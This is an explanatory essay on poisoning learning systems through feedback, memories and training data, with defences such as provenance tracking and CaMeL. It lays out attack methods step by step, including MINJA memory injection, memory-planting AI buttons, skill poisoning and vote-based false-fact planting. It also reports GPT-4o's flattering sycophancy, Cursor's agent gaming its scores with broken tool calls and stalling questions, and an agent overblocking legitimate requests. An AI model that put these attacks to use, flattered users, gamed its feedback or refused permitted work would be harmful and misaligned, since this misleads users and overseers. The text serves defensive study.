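Small samples make this easy. Suppose a safe library has succeeded in 950 of 1,000 attempts and an attacker's library in 40 of 40. An agent that picks the library with the highest success rate will choose the attacker's, which has 100% against the safe library's 95%. A more careful agent might compare the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying success rates that fit the results reasonably well. By one standard formula, these are about 93.5% for the safe library and 91.2% for the attacker's, so the agent would choose the safe one. But if the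 attacker adds 20 more successful runs, making 60 out of 60, the lower end for the malicious library rises to about 94% and the agent chooses it. Confidence intervals account for chance, but they don't correct for the attacker selecting the tasks.

Counting users instead of reports would help more, for the same reason that logins help Chatbot Arena. It would also make good new libraries take longer to gain recognition, because they have few users at first.

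### A loan against an inflated price

An attacker can make far more money by moving a price than by moving a ranking. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a lending and trading service run by self-executing programs on a blockchain. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's own token. He then offered contracts tied to that price as collateral. The software valued the contracts at the new price and let him borrow other users' money against them.

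Mango's software followed a fixed rule and was not an AI agent, but an agent with authority to lend could make the same mistake. A market price summarises recent trades. If few people trade a token, one person can make most of the trades behind its price, much as a Sybil attacker supplies most of the ratings.

The strategic classification model helps explain why the attack was so profitable. Suppose a lender lends half the market value of any collateral, and a borrower holds ten million tokens. Each $1 rise in the token's price lets the borrower take out another $5 million. With twenty million tokens, the same rise would let the borrower take out another $10 million, although raising the price might cost no more than before. If the lender doesn't limit how much of one token it accepts, the possible gain can exceed any fixed cost of moving the price.

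A lender can make an attack more expensive by using the average price over a day, which forces the attacker to keep the price high for longer, or the median across several exchanges, which forces the attacker to move prices on at least half of them. It can also limit the attacker's gain by capping loans against thinly traded tokens. Averaging over time is risky when a token really collapses, because earlier prices keep the average high and the lender goes on accepting nearly worthless collateral. A cap doesn't have this problem, but it turns away some honest borrowers.

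Eisenberg called his trades a "successful and legal trading strategy", but a jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the first two convictions in May 2025, leaving prosecutors free to try those charges again, and acquitted him of wire fraud.

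The judge found that Eisenberg had made no false statements to Mango. The platform had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" button obliged anyone to repay. Prosecutors argued that pressing the button falsely implied that the collateral was valuable. The judge disagreed, saying the software had "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral".

Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a filing dated 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared Mango's code to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause it. The appeal was undecided when DL News reported on it in 2026.

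## Memories and training examples an attacker induces others to write

An attacker who misleads a system that learns can stop once the system has stored the lesson, because the system will go on applying it, whereas an attacker who inflates a price has to keep it high until the lender acts. The web shop agent's note about the filter is an example. The attacker arranged the situation, and the agent responded sensibly and then stored its response as experience.

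### Worms that trained their own filters

In the early 2000s, computer *worms*, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, could spread faster than people could respond. Researchers therefore built software that collected copies of a new worm, looked for what they had in common, and wrote a rule to block anything similar. The software was learning from examples that the worm's author had written.

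In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked Polygraph, a program they had built. One version of Polygraph finds the strings of bytes that occur in every copy of a worm and blocks any message that contains all of them. The worm needs some of those strings to break into a machine, but its author can add others that do nothing. In one attack, every copy at first carries the same 400 useless strings, so Polygraph's rule requires all 400. Once the rule is in use, the worm drops one string and no longer matches. Polygraph then collects a new copy and corrects the rule, and the worm drops another string.

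Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines and assumed that each corrected rule took effect everywhere at once. Without the useless strings, the worm infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph stopped it, compared with about 330,000 with them.

In another attack, the attacker doesn't need to watch for new rules. Each copy of the worm includes each of α useless strings with probability p. After Polygraph has collected s copies, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared in every copy by chance, so they enter the rule. A new copy contains all of those strings with probability p^(αpˢ), which means that the rule misses a share

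1 − p^(αpˢ)

of new copies. With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the rule still misses about half of them after 200 examples.

Every example in these attacks was a real worm with the correct label, so searching the training data for mislabelled examples would not have helped.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, used similar software to attack the network it protected. The software, Autograph, flagged any machine that tried and failed to contact many addresses, and wrote rules from what that machine sent next. The attacker's machines first got themselves flagged, then sent ordinary requests for a web page that the attacker wanted to make unavailable. Autograph wrote a rule that blocked those requests, including those from honest visitors using the same browser. In tests with two attacking machines, at least eight out of ten rounds produced a harmful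 rule at every workable setting.

Testing each new rule against a sample of normal traffic is an obvious remedy, but Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker can evade it by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet. News sites often put the date in a page's address, so an attacker can induce a rule that blocks next week's pages and matches nothing in the sample. Chung and Mok (2007) later described two more attacks that this remedy can't stop.

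### Questions that change a shared memory

Some AI agents store each question they receive together with the reasoning they used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent looks up the most similar old ones and uses them as examples. If many people share the agent, one person's questions can affect the answers that others get.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, designed an attack called MINJA that uses nothing but such questions. In one test, the agent looks up hospital records, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B:

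1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A, and adds a note saying that A's data is now saved under B and that the agent should look there.
2. The agent begins its reasoning with the statement that A's data is saved under B, and looks up B. It then stores the question and its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent finds its earlier record, follows the same reasoning and stores that too.
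4. The attacker goes on shortening the note until nothing is left of it. The memory now holds an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning about B that the agent wrote itself.
5. Somebody else asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the attacker's questions because they look similar, copies the reasoning and answers with B's data.

The gradual shortening is needed because the agent retrieves records by similarity. A stored question with a strange note attached would be less similar to an honest user's question, so the agent would be less likely to retrieve it.

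Dong and colleagues measured *injection success*, the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning, and *attack success*, the share of later questions from other users that the agent answered with that reasoning. Across three agents and four sets of tasks, injection success averaged 98.2% and attack success 76.8%. Attack success was lowest for patient records (57%) and highest for a shopping agent running GPT-4o (98.9%), where the attacker redirected shoppers from one product to another. The shopping agent stored only purchases that its user found satisfactory, but this doesn't protect it when the attacker is the user.

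These tests began with an empty or almost empty memory, which favours the attacker. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless questions from other users while keeping the attacker's questions the same. The table shows attack success.

| Task | 25 harmless questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Medication | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
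| Shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

They suggest that harmless records crowd out the malicious ones in the patient-record task because its questions are short and similar whichever patient they concern. Harmless records made little difference in the other two tasks.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger effect. MINJA succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time when the agent's memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it held only six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient. Against a small Llama model, success fell from 53% to zero. When the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three, success against the two models rose again, to 38% and 27%. *SMSR* (2026) gives a formal bound on how far legitimate memories dilute an attack.

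Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital with millions of records, which seems too optimistic. The agent retrieves only the closest few records, so the total matters less than how many questions honest users have already asked about that patient, and for a new patient there might be none. Their attacker also sent two to four questions, compared with fifteen in the original tests. Still, published attacks may not work under ordinary conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for relying on an agent that stores the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

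Dong and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to screen questions. When told to look for claims that one patient's data was under another's name, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient records but none of the attacks on the shopping agent. When told more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 shopping attacks. On patient records, it caught 123 of 135 attacks with this general instruction but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

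Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA more reliably, unless the attacker took over someone's account. But users would then lose the benefit of one another's experience, which is often why designers share the memory.

### Buttons that make the user do the writing

A separate memory does not help if the attacker can get its owner to write in it. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The visitor sees a useful summary and may never notice the instruction.

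Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how often assistants stored or acted on the recommendations. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The report is good evidence that companies want to plant memories, but weak evidence that they succeed.

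If an assistant labels each memory with the person who asked for it, a planted recommendation carries the user's name. The label is accurate, because the user clicked the button and the request came from their account, but it makes an advertisement look like a personal preference. A better label would also record which link filled in the request.

These attacks leave text that defenders can search for or check. Microsoft advises companies to look for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". In MINJA, the stored reasoning contains a false statement about where a patient's data is. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing such statements with a protected database before storing them.

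### Agents that learn the wrong lesson from their own runs

Besides storing old answers, some newer agents review records of their past runs and write general rules or reusable instructions, often called *skills*. An attacker can therefore try to influence these rules and instructions instead of the records.

Several 2026 attacks still use planted text to shape what an agent learns. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), an attacker contributes run records to a pool from which an agent learns. The attacker takes the record of a spreadsheet task that succeeded and inserts an obstacle, the behaviour they want, and a successful second attempt. The behaviour then looks like the reason for the success, so the agent may write it into a skill. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), the attacker adds tasks with chosen instructions and reference answers to the set that an agent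 practises on. The agent learns a hidden behaviour, which the attacker later activates by putting a trigger in a task.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, describe an attack that uses planted text to cause a real event, which then misleads a defence. They tested SED, a defence that learns security rules from attacks on an agent. A judge model reviews each run, and if the run was harmful, SED writes a rule to prevent similar harm. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel in a simulated workplace chat. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly marked the run as harmful. But SED often wrote a rule against adding people to channels in general, when the problem was that the request had come from untrusted text.

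Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one attack, it completed 18, and in a second batch of runs, 26. It still did unrelated tasks normally and blocked the original attack in all 60 trials, so a security test would not have revealed the problem. This is a modern form of allergy attack, in which a defence learns from a real threat and then blocks honest users.

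Noor and Jiang also tried to fool the judge by planting fake audit logs and receipts as evidence that something harmful had happened, but it rejected all ten. The judge based its decisions on what the agent had done, which protects well against lies but not against an attacker who causes real harm for it to learn from.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the first hidden instruction, which three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, did not do. But SED also learned bad rules with no attacker present. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same company, and SED then wrote needlessly strict rules. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. An outsider who could cause requests for such actions might get the same result without planting any instruction, though nobody has tested this on SED.

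Other attacks rely on experiences that contain nothing false or hostile. *OEP* (2026) uses solutions that are correct for the original task but do not carry over to others, to lead the agent to write rules that are too general. *SkillPoison* (2026) arranges valid successes so that the agent keeps the behaviour but not the conditions that made it right. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), each task and resulting experience is harmless, and the harm appears only when the agent combines them.

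For example, suppose the web shop's agent may refund damaged goods without approval if they cost less than $10. Over several weeks, an attacker buys twenty items below that price and asks for refunds on the ones that arrive damaged. The agent correctly grants them and writes a skill for refunding customers as soon as they report damage. Every item in its examples cost less than $10, so the examples don't show that the price mattered. If the attacker then reports damage to a $900 camera, an agent that follows the skill will refund it without approval.

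Polygraph had the same difficulty. Its examples were real, but the attacker had chosen the features they shared, and Polygraph couldn't identify which of those features were essential. Examining each example more closely would not identify them, so the agent needs examples that differ in the right way, such as a refund request for an expensive item that a manager refused.

### Tracing, quarantine, expiry and rollback

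Designers have to decide how readily an agent learns. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving memories freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. It adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

*Recording what caused each memory* helps most after something has gone wrong. *MemAudit* (2026) tries to identify which stored memories caused harmful behaviour so that the owner can remove them. This is easier if the software around the agent records the source of each piece of information as it enters memory, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes. The record also has to survive when the agent merges old memories, which often removes their sources.

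Tracing is less useful for deciding what to store, because nearly everything the web shop's agent learns about errors begins with requests from strangers. If it refused to learn from events that outsiders could have caused, it would learn very little about running a public website.

*Quarantine* means holding back a new memory until it passes some check. A waiting period alone achieves little, because the attacker can wait too, so quarantine's value depends on the check. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score based on a model's assessment, checks of the answer and code, and a search for known attack phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, but 54 of those were poisoned.

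Noor and Jiang's check worked better. Before SED could store a new rule, a model made up eight legitimate requests of the same general kind, and the software tested whether the rule would block them. The software also looked for rules that did not depend on where a request came from. If the rule was too broad, SED could try up to twice to narrow it. The check raised the agent's success on legitimate requests from 52% to 88% without letting the original attack through. Showing SED a matching harmless example when it wrote the rule raised success to 82%. On a second model, gpt-oss-120b, the harmless example worked better than the check, raising success from 44% to 72%, while the check raised it to 60%.

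Noor and Jiang's check tested what the lesson would do in new cases, whereas the trust score rated the record. Their approach is probably better for staged events, where the record has nothing wrong with it. But like testing worm filters on past traffic, it can catch only the kinds of harm that the test cases cover. The agent also sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the stored rule was properly limited.

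*Expiry* removes memories after a set time or gives old ones less weight. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can respond by acting just before the victim does. In the test with Gemini, the poisoned memories also had such high scores that reducing them with age would not have kept any from being retrieved. But expiry does make a lasting attack harder to sustain. If the shop agent's notes lapsed after 30 days, the attacker would have to stage another flood of errors every month and risk being caught each time. The agent would also lose useful lessons, including some it might need only once a year. Removing a memory only when later evidence contradicts it avoids some of that loss, but an attacker who can stage events may be able to stage the contradiction too.

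*Rollback* restores an earlier copy of the memory. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that keep their memory and settings in files on a user's computer, assuming that an attacker had already taken control of the agent. Restoring from backups that the agent could not alter repaired every kind of corruption they tried. Choosing which backup to restore was harder, because a malicious change can look exactly like a legitimate one to the operating system. If an attacker spread twenty refund requests over several weeks, it may not be obvious when the memory was corrupted, and restoring a copy from before the first request would also erase what the agent had learned from legitimate work in those weeks. Deleting only the bad skill would lose less, but the owner would have to identify it and find any other skills the agent had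 derived from it.

The owner may also need to clear the intermediate calculations that some servers keep between a model's steps to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which leftover calculations from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text of that work was gone from the model's input. Rebuilding the calculations from the remaining text fixed all 25 cases.

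## Votes, clicks and other feedback from an attacker

Companies also use people's reactions to train the model itself. If an attacker's reactions get into that training, the false lesson can affect everyone who uses the model. An owner who finds a false memory can delete it, but a lesson learned in training has no stored note to delete.

The model produces answers, people react, and the company trains a new version to produce more of what people liked. The company then uses reactions to that version to train the next one. A reaction may be a vote, such as a click on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, or something people do anyway, such as accepting a suggested line of code. An attacker with an ordinary account can't write the model's answers but can choose what to ask and how to react.

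This loop can take only hours. In 2026, Cursor described how it uses people's interactions with its coding agent to train the agent and produce a new version every five hours. For the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

### Teaching a model a false fact by voting

A vote can only reward an answer the model gives, and a model rarely states the false claim an attacker wants to spread unless prompted. To get around this, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to pick at random between two statements, one false and one harmless, and repeat its choice. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it comes up and downvotes the harmless one. The attacker can also add a question that other users might ask, so that the model learns to connect the false statement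 with that question.

The random choice matters because the attacker can vote for the false answer only if the model sometimes gives it, and a vote would change little if the model always did. When the researchers tried such requests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time. Two open models with seven billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time, respectively.

The researchers mainly used a training method called KTO, which minimises the average of

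1 − σ(fβ[r − z₀])

over all the votes. Here f is 1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against, and r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The baseline z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has changed, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes an answer more likely if people voted for it and less likely if they voted against it, whether or not it is true.

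Hillel and colleagues mixed 200 of the attacker's examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr on them. They then tested the model without asking it to choose at random. The table shows how often it gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| What the attacker wanted | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, the "wag" | 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
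| Belief in false financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when Zephyr was tested on the open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Zephyr went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples came from the attacker. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack on code worked much better, probably because Zephyr could already write the insecure version and the votes only had to make it do so more often.

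Adding honest votes did not stop the attack. With only 100 examples of false news among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary examples covered general topics, so the attacker cast about 1% of all votes but probably nearly all the votes on that piece of news. Honest votes on the same question might have weakened the attack, as honest ratings offset fake ones in a product's average, but the experiment didn't include any.

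The researchers also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers. They call the results comparable but report only 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones, so the attack may depend heavily on the training method.

The researchers assembled the feedback themselves instead of voting on a live service, and a commercial service might filter out strange requests to choose at random. A filter for one phrase wouldn't be enough, though, because they used several wordings. The attack also needs much less access than some others. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, the attacker changes votes in an existing dataset, which an ordinary user can't do.

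### A model that learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct and safe. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

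Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

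The user trial was unlikely to catch this problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A model that had learned to win votes by flattery would do well on that measure.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that ordinary votes can help to change a deployed model's behaviour, which Hillel and colleagues could not test. But nobody was attacking the model. The votes came from users in general and pushed it towards something many people like, so we can learn little from the episode about whether a few accounts could teach ChatGPT a claim of their choosing. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much the votes contributed.

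Cursor had a similar problem without an attacker. Its coding agent learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to a summary on daily.dev. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* classifies manipulation of a feedback channel as data poisoning and harmful feedback loops as model drift. When a model first starts to misbehave, its owner may not know which is the cause.

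### Detectors that retrain on an attacker's traffic

Some intrusion detectors use recent traffic to learn what normal traffic looks like. Anyone who can send traffic can therefore influence what the detector will treat as normal.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector meant to notice *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a target with traffic, on Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find a few patterns in how traffic on the network's links usually varies. It then split each new measurement into a part that fitted those patterns and a remainder yₐ, and raised an alarm when ‖yₐ‖², the squared size of the remainder, exceeded a threshold.

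Before the flood, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route, adding more when the route is already busy. This exaggerates the natural ups and downs on that route, so the detector learns them as one of its normal patterns. The later flood then fits the pattern better and leaves a smaller remainder. The attacker needs control of machines or a router where traffic enters the network. Rubinstein and colleagues assume the attacker cannot falsify the traffic reports, so every measurement the detector learns from is correct.

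Without junk traffic, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After a week of junk traffic that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%.

The researchers also tested a slower attack, called Boiling Frog. The detector retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged. The attacker raised average traffic on the chosen links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5%, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks, and at 15% it missed more than 70%. Leaving out flagged traffic gave little protection. On the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. On the fastest, it rejected much more at first, but after a month of retraining it accepted nearly all of it.

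A rise of 5% a week comes to about 16% after three weeks. A single-week attack needed a rise of about 18% to hide half the floods, so going slowly doesn't save the attacker much traffic. It mainly avoids a sudden jump that somebody might notice. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran the slow attack on simulated traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attacker.

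A simpler detector shows how an attacker can gradually raise the limit. Suppose the web shop's agent sounds an alarm when traffic exceeds 1.5 times the previous week's average. If the average is 1,000 requests a minute, the limit is 1,500, and a flood that brings traffic to 3,000 would set off the alarm. The attacker instead adds enough requests to increase the average, and therefore the limit, by 10% each week.

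| Week of the attack | Average requests per minute | Limit in the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,650 |
| 4 | 1,464 | 2,196 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 3,215 |

After n weeks the limit is 1,500 × 1.1ⁿ, which passes 3,000 when n reaches ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3. The attacker can therefore launch the flood in week nine without setting off an alarm. A chart of the past two months would show that traffic had doubled, but the detector only compares each week with the one before.

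Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, measures spread with medians, which are harder to distort. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks of 1% or 2% growth, while the original detector missed more than half at 2%. On the faster schedules, ANTIDOTE's misses rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it detected more and more of the junk and left it out of training. It was only slightly worse than the original on clean traffic. But the researchers designed their strongest attack to fool the original detector, and Nelson leaves open how well ANTIDOTE would handle an attack designed for it.

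### What honest information the defences lose

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats collecting feedback as a design problem in which a company chooses whom to ask, what incentives to offer and how to combine the answers. Any choice that keeps out an attacker will also exclude some useful feedback.

*A limit on votes per account* forces an attacker to use more accounts. If each account had five votes, an attacker would need 40 accounts to cast the 200 votes in the main Hillel experiment, which is hardly an obstacle if accounts are free. The limit also discards most of the feedback from the heaviest users, who may be the first to run into rare faults.

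*Fixed reference data* gives a learning system a baseline that an attacker can't change. If the shop's agent also raised an alarm whenever weekly traffic was more than 30% above that of one carefully checked month, the attacker would set it off in week three. A successful advertising campaign would set it off too, and the shop would have to check another month each time its business really grew. For a language model, the reference data might be a fixed set of test questions, which helps only with the subjects it covers. In the Hillel experiments, the model learned that wags exist, but its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

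*Delayed retraining* gives people time to notice an attack, and it can also slow the attacker down. With no delay, and with perfectly steady traffic within each week, the attacker could raise the shop's traffic by 49% a week without setting off an alarm and launch the flood in week three. If the limit were instead based on the average from five weeks ago, the attacker would have to keep growth below 50% over five weeks, or about 8.4% a week, and could not launch the flood until week 14. But genuine growth of 10% a week would then cause false alarms. For a company that retrains every five hours, even a one-week delay would hold back the feedback from more than 30 versions, including complaints about faults in the newest one.

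A company can also *compare with an unexposed group*. For example, it could train a second version of its model without votes from new accounts and look for questions the two versions answer differently. It has to judge the answers by something other than votes, or it will repeat OpenAI's mistake. The second version learns nothing from honest newcomers, and some differences will arise because newcomers want different things. An attacker who has kept accounts for years will influence both versions.

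*Feedback from known raters* avoids the problem of free accounts. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) gives a strong theoretical reason for some such outside check. It proves that if a learner faces a hostile majority in some contexts, no method of combining the feedback can recover the truth, and it shows that outside audits are both necessary and sufficient. An attacker needs few votes to be the majority on an obscure subject, so a company should probably focus its audits on subjects where it has little feedback. Known raters will still miss things that only users can report, such as whether a suggested repair worked.

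Even when raters are known and honest, whoever assigns their work has some influence over the feedback. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used recorded judgments from 104 people on whether a chatbot's responses were safe. Each person supplied judgments on three responses, and each response got three judgments. If one rater is strict about health and another about politics, an organiser who knows this from their past judgments can assign each rater the subject they are strict about. The model then learns from harsher judgments, even though no rater lies or does extra work.

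In one test, the trained model labelled 72% of new responses unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments did not depend on past judgments. In another, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. This attack requires an insider who controls the assignments. In a separate test on ratings of road hazards, Liu and colleagues limited the organiser's influence by setting some assignments with a rule that did not use past judgments. A rule like that would also stop an honest organiser from using raters' records to send medical answers to the people who judge them best.

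## What provenance labels record and what they miss

*Information-flow control* judges everything an agent reads by where it came from, much as a company does when it accepts feedback only from known raters. Software attaches a provenance label to each piece of data, passes the label on to whatever the agent computes from it, and checks the labels before the agent acts. When the labels mark untrusted data, this is called *taint tracking*. Taint tracking doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by wording a false diagnosis well. But somebody has to choose the first label for each source, and it isn't obvious which label to give an accurate record of something an attacker caused.

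### Two labels and a combining rule

The simplest scheme for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives their usual order, T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may flow into untrusted data but not the other way round. The combining rule, written ⊔, picks the higher of two labels:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

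A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a common policy that permits an action only if the decision to take it and all the data it relies on carry the label T.

The web shop's agent might work through a burst of errors like this:

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the owner's instruction to keep the shop running | T |
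| 2 | It reads the number of failed requests, which the server counted | T |
| 3 | It reads the name of the page that one visitor asked for | U |
| 4 | Software joins the count and the page name into a short report | T ⊔ U = U |
| 5 | The model reads the instruction and the report, and writes a diagnosis | T ⊔ U = U |
| 6 | The agent saves the diagnosis in its notes | U |
| 7 | The model proposes turning off the filter against automated visitors | U, so the policy blocks it |

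Step 5 cautiously gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read, because the software can't detect which parts of its context the model used. An ordinary program keeps data in separate variables, but a language model reads one stream of text that may mix many sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how finely to label that stream as one of the unsolved problems.

The rule does not cover step 2. The shop's designer decided the count was trusted because the server computed it. If the report had not included the visitor's page name, the policy would have let the agent turn off the filter, even though an attacker could have sent every failed request.

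### Influence that copies nothing

Untrusted data can affect a result without appearing in it. In this program, the shop's software reads a customer's complaint:

```
turn_off_filter = false
if the complaint contains "blocked":
    turn_off_filter = true
```

The programmer wrote both possible values of `turn_off_filter`, and the program copies nothing from the complaint, but the customer still decided which value the variable got. This influence through a decision is called an *implicit flow*. A tracker can catch it by keeping an extra label, the *program-counter label*, for the decisions that led to the current line. Inside the `if`, that label is U, so the new value of `turn_off_filter` is also labeled U.

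An agent makes such decisions inside the language model, where there is no `if` statement to inspect. Suppose the shop's agent has one tool that restarts the checkout and another that turns off the filter, and neither takes any input. A customer emails to say that the security check keeps rejecting them, and the agent turns off the filter. The call contains none of the email's words, so a tracker that looks only for copied or reworded text would find nothing and treat the call as trusted, even if an attacker had sent the email.

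Tracking every possible influence avoids that mistake but soon labels everything untrusted. Suppose each record an agent reads has an independent 5% chance of being untrusted, and the agent keeps every record in its context. The chance that the context is still trusted after n records is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% after 20 records and 8% after 50. Once the agent reads an untrusted record, every later choice it makes carries the label U, including choices that have nothing to do with that record.

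Security researchers call this spread *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it for teams of agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their labels mark sensitive data but combine in the same way. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, without using a language model. When four of the 20 calls introduced the stricter label, about 5 percentage points more of the calls ended up under that label if agents passed messages through a central coordinator than if they communicated directly. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread because each agent saw less, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to remove labels.

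A more precise tracker would keep only the labels of data that influenced the model. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs those were. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels while missing a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. A policy that blocked untrusted actions stopped all 34 attack calls in the test. This is useful, but the labels now depend on an estimate, and an attacker could look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

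### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another way to limit label creep is to keep untrusted data away from the model that makes the plan. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the *Dual LLM pattern*, and Debenedetti and colleagues built on it in CaMeL (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but nothing that the tools return. It writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and when.
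2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps the tools' results in variables that the planning model never sees, and tracks where each value came from.
3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, such as an email it must summarise, it hands the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the data in the call against a security policy.

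This design guarantees that untrusted data can't add a step to the plan. A malicious email may distort the agent's summary of it, but it can't make the agent forward the user's mailbox if the plan contains no forwarding step.

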